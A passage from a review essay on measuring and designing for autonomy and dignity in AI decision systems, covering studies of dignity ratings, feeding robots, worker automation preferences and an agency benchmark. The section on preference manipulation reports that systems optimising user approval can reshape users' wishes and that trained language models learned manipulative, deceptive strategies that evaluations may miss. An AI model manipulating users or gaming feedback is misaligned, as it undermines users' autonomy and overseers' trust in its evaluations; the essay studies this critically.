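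The online studies instead compared ways of explaining a decision. One kind of explanation listed what would have changed the result, such as a higher income for the applicant. Another described a similar past customer and what that customer later did. Among 325 people who each saw one kind of explanation or none, the kind made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw four kinds for the same decision, and they rated it less fair when the explanation described a similar customer than when it listed what would have changed the result.

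Like the first group, most applicants receive one letter and have nothing to compare it with. A bank that surveys them may therefore find no complaints even if its explanation is poor. It would learn more by showing applicants several versions and asking which one they could use.

### Who decides, and what they decide

In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked workers directly about dignity. They recruited 638 North American workers and kept the answers of the 446 who passed every attention check. Each participant read up to three short scenarios in which a manager or an AI algorithm at an imaginary firm analysed an employee's data and decided for or against them on a matter such as hiring, training, promotion or dismissal. Participants then answered questions such as "Has the AI algorithm treated you with dignity?" and rated statements such as "The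 manager is treating me as if I were an object".

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to medical decisions in *Medical AI and human dignity*, with 478 participants. A health professional or an AI app either diagnosed a condition, such as skin cancer, or decided who would get a kidney or a ventilator. The researchers counted receiving a diagnosis as a favourable result because it explained the patient's symptoms.

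The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Higher ratings are better on the scale for respectful treatment and worse on the scale for being treated as an object.

| Rating and type of decision | Human, favourable | AI, favourable | Human, unfavourable | AI, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment: jobs | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Respectful treatment: diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
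| Respectful treatment: kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Treated as an object: jobs | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Treated as an object: diagnosis | 2.50 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Treated as an object: kidney or ventilator | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

In the job scenarios, people who got what they wanted felt more respected by a manager than by an algorithm, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. When the decision went against them, the difference between manager and algorithm could have been due to chance. The outcome had a larger effect than who made the decision. Managers who decided in someone's favour were rated about three quarters of a standard deviation higher for respect than managers who decided against them.

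The two scales also gave conflicting results. Participants rated an algorithm that favoured them as more respectful than a manager who turned them down, but they also felt more like an object when the algorithm decided. The choice of scale therefore determines which appears worse. In the job study, the four combinations of decision-maker and result accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much participants felt like an object.

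In the medical cases, people felt more respected when a human rather than an automated system made a diagnosis, and the outcome made no clear difference. When the decision was who would get a kidney or a ventilator, people felt more respected if they got it, and it made no clear difference whether a human decided. Perhaps people expect a doctor to listen to their symptoms, but care less about who runs a waiting list if they get the organ.

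These ratings are weak evidence about how anyone was treated. In the scenarios, the manager and the algorithm received the same data, and readers learned almost nothing else about what either did. Their answers must have come largely from their expectations of managers and software, and from disappointment. One participant felt they deserved the job and so called a manager's refusal unfair. People's expectations may also have changed since 2022, as many more now use AI. Bankins and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement, though mostly on fairly objective questions that did not affect them personally.

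An agency could raise its dignity ratings by approving more claims, without treating refused claimants any better. It should therefore survey refused claimants separately and compare their answers with those of people refused under the old process.

### Eating with a robot's help

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) invited ten wheelchair users with limited upper-body movement to eat fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. "Autonomy" in the title refers to how independently the robot acts. In the least independent version, the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, at what angle it should approach their mouth, and when. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these choices itself. The researchers also made the robot fail on purpose in some trials.

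The study found no statistically significant preference for any version, but with only ten participants it could easily have missed one. Another eight people who watched videos of an actor using the robot had no clear preference either. Responses differed more clearly by severity of impairment. Participants with more severe impairments gave higher ratings on questions about control and effort, while those with milder impairments seemed to expect more of the robot.

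Individual participants' comments are more useful than the averages. One participant with severe paralysis wanted to give a single command, set the robot's speed, and leave every other decision to the robot. Another preferred the robot to act alone unless it failed, and then to ask how to proceed. Counting the choices a system leaves to its user would misrepresent what both of them wanted. One participant had access to a robot arm that did nothing by itself, and he needed about 45 minutes to bring a piece of fruit to his mouth with it, while trials in the study took a minute and a half on average. A more independent robot would probably give him more control over his life.

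Participants said they would accept a feeding robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth properly about 25% of the time. In one deliberate error, the robot waited five seconds after the person had opened their mouth, and nobody noticed. A short delay in feeding hardly matters, but people also can't report more serious errors they don't know about, such as a biased credit score.

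*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) describes later tests outside the laboratory. Six people ate meals of their choice in places such as a cafeteria and an office, and one man used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Being able to change how much the robot did by itself helped users deal with unexpected problems. The samples are again very small, but the results support giving users that choice rather than looking for one level of automation that suits everybody.

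### What workers want to keep

In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues asked about 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations which tasks they would hand over to AI. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where AI does a task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the task depends on a human. Workers favoured automating about 46% of the tasks, and in 47 occupations they most often wanted an equal partnership. They often wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

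In *You Shall Not Pass!*, a July 2026 survey, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 developers at Microsoft to describe where they wanted AI in their work and where they did not. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers into five levels, based on the most independence the developer would allow AI on a task. In 74% of the answers, AI could at most produce work that took effect only after the developer approved it. In another 10%, AI could decide by default while the developer kept a veto, and in 16% it could work with minimal human involvement.

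Compared with development work such as coding, the odds of developers accepting a higher level of automation were about a third as large for work such as mentoring, communication and learning, and 1.67 times as large for testing, code review and security. Developers who identified strongly with a task were also less willing to give it up. One developer did not want AI to write all the code because they enjoyed coding and solving problems.

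Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if they could approve it afterwards, so the usual safeguard of an approval step may not reassure them. Identifying with a task mattered at a higher level of automation, where AI would make decisions unless the developer stopped it. The odds of accepting this were 22% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in identification with the task, and 20% higher for the same increase in how demanding the task was.

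But the measured factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Including stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. A manager who sets one level for a whole team will therefore go against many people's wishes, even if it matches the average.

The survey invitation went to 8,000 developers, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also recorded what developers said they would accept, which may differ from what they agree to when a deadline is close. It covered only the people who do the work, not the people affected by it. A caseworker might be happy to let software refuse claims, but she can't consent on behalf of the claimants.

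### Scoring assistants instead of people

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, avoid some problems of self-report by testing what AI assistants do. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment, and chose six behaviours that they think support it:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
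- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

A language model wrote simulated requests, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model scored the assistants' replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. In one test, a student working on statistics asked for help understanding a puzzling result without being told the answer. An assistant that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment got ten points, while one that just explained the result got none.

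Across 25 models, the average score ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. The differences between developers were larger. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. The order reversed on avoiding value manipulation, where xAI's models scored 52% and Anthropic's 25%, the lowest of any developer. A single score for agency would not show this reversal. In the value manipulation tests, the simulated users had unusual values, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and the assistant lost points for steering them towards conventional benefits such as money.

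Newer models sometimes did worse. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Developers have since replaced the tested models, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. They are still good evidence that support for agency does not automatically improve as models become more capable.

The researchers also asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. The marking model's scores matched the average human rating more closely than one person's ratings usually matched the average of the other raters (0.58 versus 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the low agreement among people also suggests that they have no settled idea of what supporting agency means, in which case the average is not an obvious standard to aim for.

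Some of the marking rules are open to dispute. An assistant loses points if it makes a major decision for a user who has asked it to, but according to Prunkl, people can hand over a decision without giving up their autonomy. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer assistants with lower scores, and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. The tests consist of single exchanges with simulated users. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend trials with real students, which researchers would need to find out whether an assistant that encourages learning leaves students more capable.

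### Workers who enjoy the game

Employers can control work partly through workers' enjoyment of it. The sociologist Michael Burawoy based his argument about the illusion of choice on an American factory where he had worked as a machine operator. The operators treated their production targets as a game, which they called "making out". The game relieved boredom and earned them their colleagues' respect, but it also got management the effort it wanted with fewer direct orders, an effect Burawoy called manufactured consent.

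In the white paper by Pesch and colleagues, Víctor Muñoz Sanz applies this idea to automated greenhouses that rank their workers. He argues that digital systems win workers' cooperation through play and personalisation and can hide a rising workload. He cites the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who thinks such technologies control people by gratifying them rather than disciplining them. Muñoz Sanz gives no survey results from greenhouse workers, so his argument does not show how many of them enjoy the rankings.

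A hypothetical tomato picker wears a wristband that shows her rank, and she likes seeing her name rise. She can choose her team's name and which row to pick first, but she can't slow down or swap tasks without losing her place, and the lowest-ranked pickers get fewer shifts. She might still score high on all three psychological needs in a questionnaire, because the constant feedback makes her feel competent, her team makes her feel connected, and she races because she wants to.

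Her employer could present that score as proof that the system respects her autonomy, while a critic could dismiss her enjoyment as the result of manipulation. The critic would also be disrespecting her, by overruling her judgement about her own life as the mayor overruled Wackenheim's. The critic's claim can't be tested if unhappy workers count as evidence of oppression and happy ones as evidence of manipulation.

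Margondai and colleagues face a similar difficulty with what they call preference inversion, a state in which people experience their dependence on AI as a preference. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data on whether this happens. To test it, researchers would need evidence other than what people say they prefer. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths less often after several months of regular exposure to it. The decline is evidence of lost skill but not of a changed preference, and asking the doctors how much they liked the system would probably not have revealed it.

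In the greenhouse, a researcher could first find the people whom a staff survey misses, such as pickers who quit or lost their shifts. The researcher could use the levels of METUX to ask the picker whether she likes the wristband and whether she has any energy left for her friends after work. The employer could then show her how it uses the rankings and how far the targets have risen, and the researcher could ask her again. Finally, the employer could let pickers turn the rankings off without losing pay or shifts. If she kept them on, that would be strong evidence that she endorses the game.

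Her endorsement still wouldn't show that she has enough control over her work. That depends on whether she can take a break, refuse a higher target or find another job nearby. An inspector can check the greenhouse's rules and records for breaks and targets, and the local job market for other jobs. The inspector should also ask the pickers whether they dare to take the breaks the rules allow.

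## Arguments against treating autonomy and dignity as design targets

An inspector who checks whether greenhouse pickers take their breaks uses an observable proxy for their autonomy. So do an engineer who writes a rule about assent and a researcher who calculates how many goals a person can reach. Better proxies would answer some criticisms of these methods. Other criticisms apply to every method, because their premise is that autonomy and dignity are the wrong kind of thing for a designer to aim at.

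### Raising the score by changing the person

Suppose a woman has ten wishes for her week, such as playing the piano, swimming and eating with her son, and her scheduling assistant meets six of them. If its score is the share of her wishes it meets, it scores 60%. Over the next few months, it offers her piano practice only late at night and reminds her how tired she was last time. She loses interest in the piano and in three other things the assistant could not fit in. Her diary is the same as before, but she now has only the six wishes the assistant meets, so its score is 100%.

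The objection assumes that a system built to maximise a score will use any available means of raising it. If the score depends on what a person wants, the system can raise it by changing what she wants. Quietly persuading her to give up her wishes does not make her more autonomous, so optimising the score can damage the autonomy it was supposed to protect.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the problem. In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it makes him want more, and each later one scores +100. The total is positive from the third onwards, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's reactions will make him want conspiracy theories. A system that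 planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would still favour clickbait, which scores well at first and loses users' trust later.

Some evidence suggests that real systems behave like this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models learned manipulative strategies that standard evaluations may miss, and some encouraged users' self-destructive tendencies. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study shows a platform can change people, but not that anyone intended the change.

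A designer might respond by specifying which of a person's wishes count. Suppose the woman's wishes change after the first of ten weeks. If the assistant is scored each week by the wishes she has then, its average rises from 60% to 96%. If only her final wishes count, it scores 100%. If only her original wishes count, it stays at 60% and gains nothing by changing her wishes, but it would keep trying to book things she had given up for good reasons of her own. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

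The most cautious of the eight lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction, judged by every set of wishes the person might come to have. Bob's recommender would have to leave him alone. But this test would not protect the woman. Her diary is the same whether or not the assistant changes her mind, so the two outcomes are equally good under any wishes she might have about her diary.

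She could object to the change itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not let people directly express wishes about their own wishes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommender systems learn these wishes about wishes. It adds that blocking all influence would be wrong because people sometimes consent to being influenced, for instance by asking an app to help them enjoy running.

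Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change a person. One limits regret, judged by the preferences the person has at the end. The woman's assistant would meet this limit, because by then she no longer misses the piano. Another limits conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and dropping four wishes may well have reduced that conflict. Only their limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs might rule out what the assistant did.

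The best reply is to stop scoring satisfaction. Heitzig and Potham instead count the goals a person could attain, whatever she wants now. An assistant using their measure gains nothing by narrowing her wishes, but it loses nothing either, so the designer needs a separate rule against doing so. For example, the rule could bar the assistant from arguing against a wish unless she asks it to, and could have it keep a list of her unmet wishes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly holds that people must be able to revise their ends, and to refuse or leave a system. The objection defeats the case for maximising satisfaction in the name of autonomy, but it has little force against rules like these.

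### Dignity is not an amount

One argument is that a designer who tries to maximise dignity misunderstands what it is. It makes sense to maximise something only if there can be more or less of it, and if a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Intrinsic dignity is the same for everyone, and treating fifty patients well does not reduce what a hospital owes to another.

Status dignity comes in degrees, so a care home can sensibly try to raise its residents' standing. For intrinsic dignity, the best reply is to specify violations and forbid them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to give some values this kind of priority: treat them as constraints, or rank them so far above other values that no amount of the others can outweigh them.

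A constraint works as long as at least one option satisfies it. Suppose a care home has one carer at night, and software decides whom she helps first. The home requires every resident who rings to have been to the toilet within 20 minutes. Three residents ring at once. Ada needs 20 minutes of help, and Ben and Cleo need 10 minutes each. Helping all three takes 40 minutes, so no order satisfies the rule, and software that may choose only permitted actions would send the carer to nobody.

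The obvious fix is to have the software break the rule as few times as possible. If the carer helps Ben and Cleo first, only Ada waits too long. If the carer helps Ada any earlier, two people do. Because Ada needs the most help, minimising the number of violations means that she comes last, and bears the violation, every time these three ring together. The home could instead require that nobody come last twice in a row, which would treat the three as equals but produce more violations in total.

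Someone still waits too long. But if violating a person's dignity means treating them as though they had none, a resident who waits because it is her turn has a weak complaint against the carer. She has a better one against the managers if they put one carer on duty knowing someone would wait too long. With two carers, one could help Ada while the other helped Ben and then Cleo, and all three would be finished within 20 minutes. The constraint should therefore apply to the staff rota as well as the software.

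Extra staff cannot resolve every dilemma. A resident with dementia may soil her clothes and fight off anyone who tries to change them. Holding her down humiliates her, and so does leaving her in soiled clothes. The carers have to judge which is worse, or try again in half an hour with someone she trusts. They can compare the two wrongs without treating her dignity as a quantity. But they can't decide from a list of prohibitions, and software that reaches this point should call a person.

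Designers may try to escape such dilemmas by loosening the constraint. Kanwal and Tran attach a tolerance to their limits on conflict and regret, which is reasonable because nobody's life is free of either. A similar tolerance would be a poor model for dignity, because allowing three humiliations a month in a home means accepting them in advance.

### Words that describe and judge at once

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. *Making Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of health, which refers to facts about an organism and also implies that its condition is good. "Humiliating" and "manipulative" are thick in the same way. Applying such words requires a value judgement, and people who fully understand the words disagree about these judgements. The objection is that a proxy for a thick concept reflects one side's view while looking like a neutral measurement. Once a deployer rewards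 the proxy, people and machines also learn to raise it without serving the value it stands for.

According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), designers who define trust as reliance on accurate information will build something different from designers who define it as a belief in someone's goodwill. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) finds that people who define artificial general intelligence often fail to acknowledge the political and social values in their definitions.

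*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a value can change as it passes through an organisation. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in the recommender system, daily active users in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the market. All three figures can be accurate and still rise because of compulsive scrolling. A care home could similarly report on dignity by stating that its robot knocked before 99% of its visits, even if the robot never waits for an answer.

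If the argument is meant to rule out all proxies, it would also rule out measuring blood pressure, because health is a thick concept too. Blood pressure is a useful measure because doctors don't mistake it for the whole of health, and because a patient can say that she feels ill despite a normal reading. The care home can treat its count of knocks the same way if it publishes what it counts, who chose the measure and why, and asks residents what the count misses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists questions that would help, including whether a value can be measured with little loss and whose value it is. Replacing "dignity" with a more specific word, as Macklin suggested, would not solve the problem, because "harm" is also a thick concept.

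Publishing the choice keeps the proxy from settling the dispute unnoticed, but gaming is a harder problem to prevent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* concludes that any form of feedback will be at least somewhat open to gaming. An inspector can limit the damage by varying the checks and not using their results to set staff pay or train the robot.

### Deciding for somebody else

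Anyone who specifies another person's autonomy has to decide which of her choices matter. If respecting her autonomy means leaving that decision to her, the specification is itself disrespectful, even if it is well meant.

Technology for disabled people shows why this is a serious objection. Janna van Grunsven and Sabine Roeser, whose 2022 paper Pesch and colleagues cite, call the idea of autonomy behind many assistive designs "ableist" because it imposes a non-disabled way of life on people who may have developed their own understanding of autonomy.

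The makers of a powered frame that lets a wheelchair user walk might measure her autonomy by the minutes she spends on her feet. She might take fifteen minutes to reach the corner shop in the frame, but be able to cross town alone in her chair. If her insurer bought the frame because of its score and stopped paying for repairs to the chair, she would have less control over her life than before.

Even if the makers specify nothing, they still decide for her, because every device makes some activities easier and others harder. They lacked the authority to decide alone, so the best reply is to let her help write the specification. Pesch and colleagues take two questions for this purpose from the philosopher Joel Anderson: what gets you autonomy in this setting, and what does autonomy get you? People need a driving licence before they can drive, for instance, and it gives them the freedom to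 go where they like. The wheelchair user might say that a chair in good repair gets her autonomy, and that autonomy gets her to work. The makers could then measure the journeys she can make, and leave the frame to people who want it.

This reply works less well for a process that thousands of people share. A benefits office can let each claimant choose how it contacts her, but it can't apply a different standard of evidence to each claim. Someone has to set that standard on other people's behalf, so the office needs a fair way to choose who sets it.

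### Cases nobody foresaw

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance (quoted by Calinescu and colleagues). Any specification is finite, so it will omit some cases, and someone's dignity may be at stake in one of them. A system that only follows its specification will therefore sometimes violate the value it was built to serve.

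*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that AI systems themselves create situations that their rules do not fit. A benefits office might, for example, tell its staff to give weight to a carefully written letter because it shows effort. That rule makes little sense once most claimants ask a language model to write their letters. The paper argues that retraining a system on new data about people's preferences does not solve this, because people express those preferences in the old concepts. That seems too strong, since claimants and staff who have lived through the change can explain what effort and honesty now look like.

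The best reply to Turing's point is that laws don't cover every case either, and legal systems handle the gaps through courts, appeals and amendments. A specification can likewise include a rule for cases it doesn't cover, such as stopping and calling a person. This works only if somebody notices that the case is unusual. The bank's software didn't flag the plasterer's phone bill as unusual, so he also needed a way to object.

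van Lier and colleagues propose a further safeguard for learning robots, which is to introduce them in stages, as a social experiment. Developers would first establish what a robot can do and which settings suit it. They would then assess what it learns in public settings before allowing it into private ones, and they could stop at any stage. The paper compares robots to playground equipment, some of which now burns children because temperatures have risen. Its designers may not have listed that hazard, but someone who keeps inspecting the playground can find it. The incompleteness of rules is a strong argument against leaving a specification unattended, but a weak one against writing it.

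### Specifying less

One answer to these objections is to write few requirements and limit them to one domain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. For broader systems, they recommend standards suited to the system's role. They argue that developers already do this without saying so. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

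A minimal scheduling assistant would book what its user entered, tell her about clashes and leave her to resolve them. She would go without advice she might have wanted, but the assistant would have no reason to try to change her preferences. An assistant that handles her whole life is riskier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded in many contexts may steer her towards those where reward is easiest to earn, for example by persuading her to give it simpler instructions. They suggest designing it to have no preference between contexts, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

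Minimal specifications give a designer less opportunity to impose a view of the good life, but they also leave a lot out. A claims system could satisfy a few modest rules about letters and still make claimants wait six weeks for money. Rules for one landlord's software would not help a tenant whom every landlord rejects because of the same screening score.

### Letting people negotiate and object

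Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. This is the best answer to who may set them, because people exercise autonomy by taking part. But counting votes is not enough. If most of the people who label training data fail to recognise a form of abuse, a system that weights all their labels equally will permit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority, and sometimes a veto, to those whom the harm affects most directly. In a benefits office, claimants could veto the wording of letters that accuse them of fraud, even if most taxpayers liked it.

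Agreement can still be weak evidence that a procedure is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues cite a distinction between risks that people accept and risks that are ethically acceptable. People may accept a risk because they lack information or alternatives. For example, a claimant who urgently needs money may agree to almost any procedure. Negotiation is also slow. Edelman and colleagues point out that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. People can also agree to humiliate someone who isn't present. A fair procedure therefore needs some constraints that nobody may bargain away, and a right to reopen the agreement.

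### Asking for reasons

The most ambitious answer is to replace preferences with values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it records only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that learning what people prefer requires introspection and discussion as well as watching what they choose. The woman's diary, for instance, shows that she stopped playing the piano but not whether she lost interest or was discouraged.

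Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three steps. The person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those judgements against each other where she can, and then decides. Some options may remain unranked. A good assistant would help her make an informed choice among those without pretending to know which was best.

*Full-Stack Alignment* calls for "thick models of value", which impose some structure on what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. In one example, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree on these considerations, whereas asking for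 preferences would divide them into two camps and asking for free text might produce slogans.

These models could also help distinguish growth from manipulation. On one account the paper describes, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission. The scheduling assistant's user could then ask whether giving up the piano had corrected a mistake or she had just been worn down.

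This is a better question than whether she is satisfied, but the approach is at an early stage. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Kanwal and Tran criticize the proposal for lacking mechanisms to train or control a system. Heitzig and Potham had this proposal in mind when they objected that values require more understanding from AI, although Heitzig also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that they have not settled how an assistant should help someone whose considered preferences change through drift, choice or an addictive environment.

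Richer models also reopen the dispute about who decides. Edelman and colleagues describe one version that leaves out anything, such as wealth, that a person wants only as a means to something else. If a claimant says the money is what matters to her, the interviewer might keep looking for something deeper. Her reasons could tell the office a good deal about what she finds humiliating, but it owes her decent treatment whatever they are. Likewise, the hospital should cover the unconscious patient in its corridor even though nobody can interview her.
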